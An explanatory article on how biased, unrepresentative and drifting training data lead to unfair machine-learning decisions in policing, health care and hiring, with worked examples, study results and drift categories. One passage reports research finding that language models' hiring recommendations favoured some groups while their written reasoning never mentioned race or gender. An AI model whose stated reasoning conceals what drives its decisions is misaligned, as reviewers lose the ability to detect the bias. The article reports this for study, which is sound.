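# Biased, drifting and self-reinforcing training data: how they cause unfair decisions, and what datasheets, audits and drift monitors catch

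## How a training set comes to misrepresent the world

Banks, hospitals and police forces use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, which patients need extra care and where to send patrols. These systems find patterns in records of earlier cases and apply them to new ones, which works only as far as the records resemble the new cases. Often they do not, because records can reflect discrimination by the institutions that kept them, omit people those institutions never saw, go out of date, or reflect the system's own earlier decisions. A representation failure is a mismatch between the data a system learns from and the people or events it is used on.

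A model is a function that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. The recorded outcome it learns to predict is the label. Training data are past cases with both features and label on file. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use loan approval as their example. The features might be income, occupation and debt history, and the label whether the person repaid an earlier loan. A team with records of 1,000 past borrowers might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model and hold back 300 for a final test. Those 300 come from the same file as the 600, so the test cannot expose a flaw that runs through the whole file. The file also may not resemble the target population, meaning the people, places or events about which the deployed system will make decisions (Suresh and Guttag call this the "use population").

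### From event to record

Several steps connect the world to a model, and cases can drop out or change at each one. Someone may observe an event, such as a theft, and may then record it by phoning the police or writing a report. An analyst gathers records into a dataset and chooses which years, places and columns to keep. A developer fits a model to the dataset. An official acts on the model's output, and the resulting patrol, arrest or loan creates new records. Training a later model on those records creates a feedback loop.

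Few of these records were originally collected as training data. *Slow data public health* distinguishes "designed" data, which surveys and registries collect by a documented method to describe a population, from "organic" data, which are a by-product of another activity, such as treating patients. Police files are organic data because officers create them while dealing with incidents, and they cover only the crime that officers came across or were told about.

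A simple relation covers the first part of the chain:

expected records = true events × probability that an event is observed and recorded

In a hypothetical city, districts A and B each have 100 crimes in a year. Police patrol A heavily and B lightly, so they observe 40% of the crimes in A and 10% of those in B. If officers record every crime they observe, the file holds 40 crimes for A and 10 for B. An analyst with only the file would conclude that A has four times as much crime as B, even though all 50 records describe crimes that took place.

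Counts alone cannot reveal the error, because 40 records could come from 100 crimes observed at 40% or 400 crimes observed at 10%. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved a version of this for residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees. They also simulated five types of incident that residents reported at the same rate, 2.0, but that occurred with different frequency. Estimates of the reporting rate from counts alone ranged from 1.2 for the rarest type to 6.0 for the most common. Their method instead uses duplicate reports, since the first report establishes that an incident exists and the pace of further reports shows how readily people there report. In New York, people reported incidents in downtown Manhattan at three times the rate of incidents in Queens, after adjustment for the type of incident. Liu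 and colleagues name arrest data in predictive policing as another case where counts are hard to interpret, but their method probably does not work for much of what patrols find, because it needs repeat reports and an officer who sees a drug sale records it only once.

Crimes enter police records either because officers observe them or because a victim or witness reports them. Reporting is uneven too. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of households about crimes they suffered, including those they never took to the police. Using its 2020–2023 data, Wang and Thompson (2025) estimated in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* that police learned of 38% of violent victimizations of urban residents, 43% of those of suburban residents and 51% of those of rural residents. The same number of victimizations would therefore produce fewer reports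 in urban areas than in rural ones. For robbery, however, the urban figure was higher than the suburban one (63% against 49%), so any correction for unreported crime would have to vary by type of crime as well as by place.

The type of crime matters even more. In 2024, police heard of 75% of motor vehicle thefts but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). Victims' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal and a belief that police would not or could not help. Reporting also changes over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) estimates how much a college's count could change if the true number of assaults stayed fixed and only the probability of reporting varied. In 2019, Ursinus College had a much higher estimated probability of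 reporting than Temple University, and a change in reporting was less likely to increase the count there than at Temple.

More crimes drop out of the data after the police record them. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) uses data from 17,075 of 19,558 enrolled agencies. Those agencies cover 96.2% of the enrolled population, which leaves out places where nearly 13 million people live.

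### Where the faults enter

A dataset can fail in ways other than unequal observation. It may leave a group out or contain too few of its members. It may record the wrong outcome, or record the right one more accurately for some people than for others. It may be accurate about a past that was itself unfair, or describe a world that has since changed. Suresh and Guttag's classification of seven sources of harm is useful here because it sorts them by the stage at which they arise, and the stage largely determines what could fix them.

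| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example from Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data reflect the world accurately, and the world is or was unfair | Software trained on large bodies of text associates "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The sample under-represents part of the population, and the model works badly for some of the people it meets | Image collections drawn mostly from North America and Western Europe |
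| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, or its accuracy differs between groups | Arrests standing in for crime |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Tweets that look aggressive but quote a local rapper |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens gaps in performance | Compact models that lose accuracy on rare cases |
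| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the target population | Face benchmarks with few images of dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended task | Scores of reoffending risk used to set the length of a sentence |

Historical, representation and measurement bias are in the data, while the other four come from how people build, test and use the model. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, the data on the two districts has sampling bias if each crime is the unit, because crimes in A are more likely than crimes in B to be included, but measurement bias if each district is the unit and its number of crimes is the label. Suresh and Guttag also count it as measurement bias when a factory site shows more errors because managers monitor it more strictly, whatever the quality of its work. A proxy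 label is a recorded outcome used in place of the one of interest, such as arrests in place of crimes.

Representation bias can arise when the developer draws on the wrong population. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and data from the Boston of 30 years ago will probably not represent Boston today. Change in the world after deployment is called drift. Representation bias can also arise from uneven sampling, as when records of an infectious disease cover only patients ill enough for doctors to screen. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, is meant to cover natural images in general, but about 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom, for instance, when the photograph came from Pakistan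 or India.

Even when sampling is done correctly, a dataset can contain few examples of some groups. Pregnant people, for instance, may be only 5% of the cases in a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, so a model has less data about them to learn from. Developers commonly discard features that few people share, which can make this worse. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) describes a prototype in which this pruning kept 149 of 150 features common to the whole population, 91 of 120 features typical of subgroups, and 1 of 300 features peculiar to individuals. All the people whom the remaining features described poorly belonged to the same subgroup.

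### What "representative" can mean

The obvious remedy, representative data, can mean several things, and those meanings can conflict. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the dispute over the term to 1895, when the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying a population through a sample that formed an "approximate miniature" of it. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the term to the sampling method instead. On his account, each unit must have a known chance of selection, so that the analyst can weight the results back to the population even if the sample is lopsided. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) extends this idea to the choice of training sets.

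Three meanings of "representative" matter most for a training set. The data may contain groups in the same proportions as the population, cover every relevant group well enough for a model to learn from, or match the place and time in which the model will be used. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses US Census data to show that the first two conflict.

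Suppose a clinic can collect 1,000 patient records and 5% of its patients are pregnant. A sample that matches the population contains 50 pregnant patients. If the model errs on about 10% of pregnant patients, an estimate of that error rate from 50 cases has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 500 pregnant patients, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, so the clinic has good reason to oversample them. But the balanced sample misrepresents the clinic's patients as a whole. If 20% of pregnant patients and 4% of the others have some condition, its true frequency is 4.8%, but the raw average in the balanced sample is 12%. Weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of selection restores 4.8%. The clinic can do this because it set those chances. For organic data, such as the police file of districts A and B, usually nobody knows the chances of selection.

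Neither design helps much if a hospital in another city, with different patients, adopts the model. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), which examines racial bias in skin-cancer detection, argues that even a perfect sample of one population does not show how well a model will perform in another. Chasalow and Levy seem right that "representative" can rarely stand alone, since readers need to know what the data are representative of. For example, a dataset with every police record from both districts is a complete collection of police records but a poor sample of crimes.

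### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more data on a group for which a model performs badly can help if the group is underrepresented, but it doesn't correct a flawed method of measurement. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, so he adds many more women's applications, but sees no change. The medical data had sound labels but too few women. In the hiring data, the labels were human ratings of candidates, and these ratings allowed the model to discriminate. Every new application came with another rating of the same kind.

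An estimate can be wrong because of chance error, which shrinks as records accumulate, or systematic error, which does not. Of the two districts, A's estimated share of crime from 50 records is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. With 5,000 records gathered under the same patrols, the estimate is still 80%, and the interval narrows to about 79% to 81%. The true share is 50%, so a hundred times as much data has only made the wrong estimate look more certain.

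A large sample can still be unrepresentative. The *Literary Digest* poll failed in the 1936 US election, and George Gallup, who was promoting his own polls, blamed the failure on putting sample size ahead of representativeness. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with official vaccination figures. Both surveys overstated uptake. The larger one, which had a median of 25,000 responses and no random selection, was off by 37% on average, while a designed survey with about 2,700 responses was off by 14%.

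*Missing data as data* gives a formula for the size of random sample that would be as accurate as a self-selected one:

effective sample size ≈ [f / (1 − f)] × [1 / ρ²]

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, and ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity under study. If the dataset covers two million people from a population of 200 million, f is 1%. If ρ is 0.005, a correlation few analysts would notice, the two million records are about as informative as 400 randomly sampled ones.

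An estimate of the chance that police observe a crime would help correct the counts for the two districts. Dividing the recorded counts, 40 and 10, by chances of 0.4 and 0.1 gives 100 crimes in each district. The estimated chances have to come from outside the file, perhaps from a survey of victims, but surveys have faults too. For 2024, the US victimization survey ran its old and new questionnaires side by side. The old one produced an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimizations. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 8.2 million from the new one. In 2025, only 53% of eligible households completed interviews, and the survey lost its October and November interviews because of a lapse in government funding.

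## How past discrimination in records becomes an unfair recommendation

Complete and accurate records can still lead to unfair recommendations if the label is a proxy, such as a patient's medical bills used in place of how ill the patient is.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to the patients who need it most. It has no direct measure of need, so it trains a model to predict the yearly cost of each patient's care. For patients in group A, that cost is 1,000 times need. Patients in group B find it harder to get appointments, so their cost is only 700 times need. The hospital gives extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least 7,000, so a patient from A qualifies at a need of 7 and a patient from B at a need of 10.

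Suppose each group has 100 patients at every whole level of need from 1 to 10. Even if the model forecast every bill to the dollar, the programme would take 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. Training on more bills would not change that. A cut-off of 4,900 for group B or a label that measured need would.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found the same problem in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely inspect them, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, as well as data on the patients' later health. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims,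 but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

The researchers compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at a given score. But costs were similar. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the algorithm predicted its label, cost, about equally well for both groups. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain this difference.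 Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as lower trust in doctors and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

To estimate the effect on admissions, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses illnesses the patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance, so another experiment is probably a better guide to how much a new label can help. The team trained three models in the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data.

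| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, though that group then accounted for less of the total cost. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide, which provides some evidence that the finding isn't specific to one hospital. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

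### Predicting what earlier managers chose

A label can also be a past human judgement, such as the ratings of job candidates in Suresh and Guttag's example. A model that predicts these labels well will reproduce any prejudice in those judgements.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example, although the public account of it is thin. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 an Amazon team built software that gave job applicants one to five stars, based on patterns in CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. According to the ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, it marked down CVs that contained the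 word "women's", and graduates of certain women's colleges. Dastin reports that engineers neutralised particular terms but could not guarantee that the model would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon eventually closed the project, though bias may not have been the only reason, since the tool was also returning results almost at random.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Other developers face the same difficulty as the engineers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women applied to a firm, and its managers hired 60% of the men and 30% of the women. A developer deletes the gender column from the hiring records and trains a model on them to predict who was hired. The remaining features include membership of a women's engineering society, which appears on 20% of the women's CVs and none of the men's.

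CVs that mention the society have a past hiring rate of 30%, and the rest, from 1,000 men and 800 women, have a rate of 46.7%. The model uses these rates as its scores. Women's average score is then 43.3% and men's is 46.7%, so deleting gender has cut the gap from 30 points to about 3. The remaining gap comes entirely from the lower scores of women who list the society. If 90% of the women's CVs contained a clue like this, the gap would be about 25 points. A real CV has many weak clues, such as colleges, hobbies and turns of phrase, and a flexible model can combine them.

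Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how much such clues reveal to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and made 620 versions, which differed only in a closing passage about activities and interests. Nine models had to choose among five ethnic or cultural backgrounds or answer that they could not tell. The models identified the intended background in about 76% of cases. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender remained strongly recoverable from anonymised German résumés, but ethnicity only weakly.

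A model that can infer a person's background does not necessarily act on it. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Whether a model uses a clue depends largely on whether the clue helped it predict the label in training.

Deleting the attribute also makes unfairness harder to find. The hospital algorithm already excluded race, and Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the gap only because the hospital kept separate records of patients' race.

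### When a group has little data

Past exclusion can also do harm by leaving few records. A lender that refused a group for decades has little data on which people in that group repay loans, even if every label in its records is correct.

For a standard linear regression, there is a simple approximation for the error that comes from having a limited sample:

extra squared error ≈ σ² × p / n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, p is the number of features and n is the number of cases. With 20 features, a noise variance of 100 and a separate model for each group, a group with 9,500 cases has an extra error of about 0.2, and a group with 500 cases has one of 4. Another 1,000 cases would cut the smaller group's extra error to about 1.3 but barely change the larger group's.

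Developers often fit one model to everyone instead, which lets a small group benefit from patterns it shares with the majority. The trouble comes where the groups differ. Suppose 95% of patients need 10 mg of a drug and 5% need 20 mg, and the model has no feature that separates them. The single dose that minimises average squared error is the weighted average:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5 mg

The squared error is then 0.25 for the majority and 90.25 for the minority, with an average of 4.75. A dose of 15 mg would give both groups the same error but raise the average to 25, so ordinary training produces 10.5 mg. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would give the same answer. A feature that distinguishes the groups would help, but it may be the attribute that a developer deleted for the sake of fairness.

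More accurate predictions can also widen gaps between groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2022 study of US credit markets by Fuster and colleagues, in which machine learning improved predictions overall but increased disparities between racial groups because some groups benefited more than others.

### Language models that assess job applicants

An LLM that screens job applicants can pick up past discrimination from the text used to train it, even if it was not trained on the employer's own hiring records. Developers then train the model further to shape its answers, and this training may remove a bias, leave it in place or reverse it.

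Most experiments borrow a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms in a US experiment published in 2022. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names.

Gao and colleagues gave 14 LLMs the same kind of test, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the reversal. That seems plausible, but they did not test it and had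 only one model from 2023.

The gap also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then kept those instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. A college affiliation could produce a racial gap even without a name. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter reading it would have seen no sign of the bias.

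Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the open models' internal activations. They found the directions that distinguish Black from White candidates and male from female candidates, and moved every application to the midpoint along each. This typically brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5 points.

More recent models look closer to neutral, at least in simple tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applicants singly, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White candidates was 0.2 points for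 the five models pooled, and the confidence interval ruled out a gap as large as 1 point. But neither Vohra and Ravikiran nor Gao and colleagues added the company descriptions that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests, so their results are weak evidence about prompts of that kind.

Other experiments find disadvantages for women or minorities, and differences in design probably explain part of the conflict:

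- **Pay.** Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher. Those versions also described men and women in different words ("decisive" against "empathetic", for example). With the wording held constant in a subset of 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.
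- **Hiring against pay.** Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and 2024. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them offered her less money.
- **The job advertisement.** In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), assertive wording in an advertisement lowered six models' scores for women, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered scores for non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit statement of the candidate's demographic group, which is a different signal from a name.

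The form of the question can make a model look biased when it is not. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. Once they allowed ties, most models called nearly every pair a tie and the disparity disappeared. The forced choices had mostly followed the order of the résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an advantage for the candidate listed first, about as large as any demographic effect they measured. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which used Indian names, reports strong position effects and no overall difference by name.

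An employer would need to test the particular model with the prompt and decision rule it plans to use, because these findings do not show that LLMs in general favour or disfavour any group.

### Language models that recommend care

Results in medicine conflict as well. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models 56 written cases of patients in pain, varying the patient across four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's identity and others implied it with a name. In the larger of the two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. Earlier researchers had found significant differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a similar set of cases, so newer models again appear less biased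 than older ones.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male reference patients received the higher dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

Audits of triage, in which a clinician decides how urgently a patient needs care, have found larger effects. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one medical model changed its answer in about 75% of cases when only the patient's demographic details changed. The other models did so in 3% to 29% of cases. An earlier audit by Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases.

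Some of these changes may have nothing to do with demographics, because LLMs can answer the same question differently on a second run. Young and Matthews cite tests of six models in which the clinical action changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of identical runs. This variation is unlikely to explain a 75% rate of change, but it might explain most of a 10% rate. Researchers can separate demographic effects from noise by running unchanged cases repeatedly and checking whether the changes consistently favour one group.

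With images, the effects seem small. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in accuracy on text cases, while two other models showed small differences under some prompts.

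### Whether the model is fairer than the people it replaces

Employers and hospitals could accept that a model is biased and still prefer it because they think people are worse. This objection is serious because there is strong evidence of human bias. Young and Matthews describe one group of emergency patients in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. A model that treated women and men alike would be an improvement.

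Most of the available comparisons involve conditions too different to be conclusive. Gao and colleagues compare their models' gaps with the one that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers, but those employers were filling real vacancies, while the models could accept any number of applicants. Likewise, a null result on written cases does not show how a model would affect treatment in a busy emergency department.

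Obermeyer and colleagues checked how doctors used the hospital algorithm's scores. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%. Human review therefore corrected little of the bias. But this comparison doesn't show whom the doctors would have chosen without the algorithm, because its scores determined which patients they considered.

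*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, between ten physicians and five older LLMs on triage cases. The researchers altered the patient's gender or tone of voice and measured accuracy against the physicians' majority view of the original case. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. In cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the alteration, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These figures probably overstate the physicians' advantage, because their own views defined the right answer and the researchers excluded cases where their majority had shifted. In several models, changes of tone also reduced accuracy more than changes of gender, so the result is mainly about sensitivity to wording.

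A fair comparison of recruiters and a hiring model would give both the same applications, with names assigned at random, and the same number of interview places. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes extending its experiment to human recruiters in this way. Researchers would also need a measure of applicant quality that came from neither the recruiters nor the model, such as a work-sample test that every applicant takes. Past job performance would not work, because it exists only for people who were hired. Another group of recruiters should see the model's recommendations before deciding, since many employers will use it that way. If the model did well, an employer could randomly assign real vacancies to the old process or the new one and compare who gets interviews.

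Even a model that is less biased on average than recruiters could do more harm to some applicants. Managers differ, so an applicant unfairly rejected by one firm may do better at the next. If many firms use the same software, the same error can count against an applicant at all of them. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

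## How data go out of date after a model is deployed

A model learns from past data, so it can go out of date even if it had sound labels and plenty of data on every group. A hospital that trains a model on records from 2013 and still uses it in 2023 is assuming that its patients, treatments and paperwork have stayed much the same.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for the features of a case and y for its outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

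P(x, y) = P(y given x) × P(x) = P(x given y) × P(y)

Most predictive models estimate P(y given x), the probability of an outcome for a case with particular features. Drift has occurred if P(x, y) differs between two dates. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts drift by the part that changes:

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) |
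| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) |
| Concept drift | P(y given x) | P(x) |

Real changes often combine these. Definitions of the terms also vary. For example, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution.

Surgery at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals provides an example of a change in P(x). *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.74 million operations there, and women's share of them rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. If patients with the same features faced the same risks throughout, this was pure covariate shift. A perfect model of P(y given x) would be unaffected, but real models tend to be less accurate on the kinds of cases that were rare in training, so their average error can rise as those cases become more common.

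Flu season brings label shift. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a patient with a fever has flu:

P(flu given fever) = 0.8 × P(flu) / [0.8 × P(flu) + 0.1 × (1 − P(flu))]

In summer, when 2% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 14% chance of having it. In winter, when 20% have flu, the chance is 67%. Flu causes fever as often as before, but a model trained in summer would give probabilities that are far too low in winter. It would still rank patients with a fever above those without one. If the clinic knows the new rate of flu, it can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule without retraining the model.

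In concept drift, the same features come to imply a different outcome. A new treatment can cause this by making a once-deadly disease survivable. A new rule about how to record an event can also cause it, even if nothing else has changed.

### When the records change and the world does not

In April 2025 the Home Office clarified its counting rules for police in England and Wales. If someone steals from a shop and uses or threatens violence against staff, even just to escape, police should record a robbery of business property. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) that recorded robberies of business property rose 67% in the year to June 2026, to 31,089. Total recorded robbery rose 10%, although robbery of personal property fell 7%. ONS attributes the overall rise mainly to better recording. A model that forecasts robbery from these records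 could treat the change in recording as a real increase in robberies at shops.

Some of that rise may be real, but an American example shows the effect of changing a definition alone. In 2013 the FBI broadened its definition of rape to include male victims and more kinds of assault. Its *Rape addendum* (2014) applied both definitions to the same year's reports and counted 26,994 offences under the old one and 38,250 under the new one, an increase of 41.7%. Some police agencies could not update their systems at once, so neighbouring cities might have classified the same kind of assault differently.

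A change in patrols can also alter the crime records. If police in the hypothetical city patrol district B more heavily and observe 20% of its 100 crimes instead of 10%, the number of recorded crimes rises from 10 to 20 even though the true number is still 100.

The features can change as well as the labels. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, built models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained the models on records from 2008–2010 and tested them on later years. In October 2015 the hospital switched its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which did not appear in the training data. The table gives a neural network's results as AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

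| Features | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |

The codes had added almost nothing to the model's accuracy. When the researchers mixed patients from all years in training and testing, the AUC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. Many developers test models on a random mixture like this, which here would not have revealed the later collapse.

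Removing the codes did not prevent all of the decline. Doctors had begun to take fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay, and the definition of sepsis depends partly on when they order those samples. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12, so the label had changed too. Yang and colleagues did not have the commercial product itself, which is sold by Epic, a supplier of health-record software. They built a copy from its published feature list and never retrained it. Their results therefore show what can happen to a model left unchanged, and Epic's product may have fared better.

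### Sudden, gradual and seasonal drift

The change of diagnosis codes and the arrival of COVID-19 were both sudden drift. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose 43% early in the pandemic. Slower change takes two forms, which *CaDrift* (2026) calls gradual and incremental. In gradual drift, old and new patterns coexist for a time, as the two definitions of rape did. Incremental drift happens in small steps, as with the rising share of women among VA surgical patients. Drift can also recur with the seasons. Davis and colleagues included the month of surgery as a feature in their pneumonia model, but its accuracy still varied seasonally.

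Retraining on recent data works best when a change is lasting and there are enough new cases with known outcomes. For instance, a model retrained on records with ICD-10 codes can use those codes. Regular retraining also keeps a model from falling far behind incremental drift. But right after a sudden change, there are few new cases to learn from, and their outcomes take time to observe. A lender that predicts default within a year has to wait a year to label its newest loans.

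When drift is seasonal, the most recent data can be the wrong data to train on. If a clinic retrained its flu model each winter on the previous month's patients, the model would still give a 67% probability of flu in summer, when the correct figure would be 14%. Training on several full years of data, with the season as a feature, would work better.

Even without seasons, the latest year alone may be too little. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts among patients with mental-health diagnoses at a Boston hospital group, using records from 2005 to 2021. They measured how a model ages by comparing it with a new model on the same patients:

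relative loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

A model whose AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.75 has lost about 17% of its margin over chance (0.5). Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% after eight years, while those trained on all years to date lost 12.1%. The single-year models were also worse when new, with a mean AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.800 for the all-years models. Xiong and colleagues' method lost 7.65%. It searches for a model that performs well under many plausible mixtures of past and present patterns, so it protects less against unprecedented events.

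Retraining can also introduce new errors, because recent records have faults of their own. If police retrained a crime model after increasing patrols in district B, the model would treat a doubling in recorded crime there as a doubling in actual crime. The model's own recommendations may have caused the extra patrols.

### How quickly models have decayed in practice

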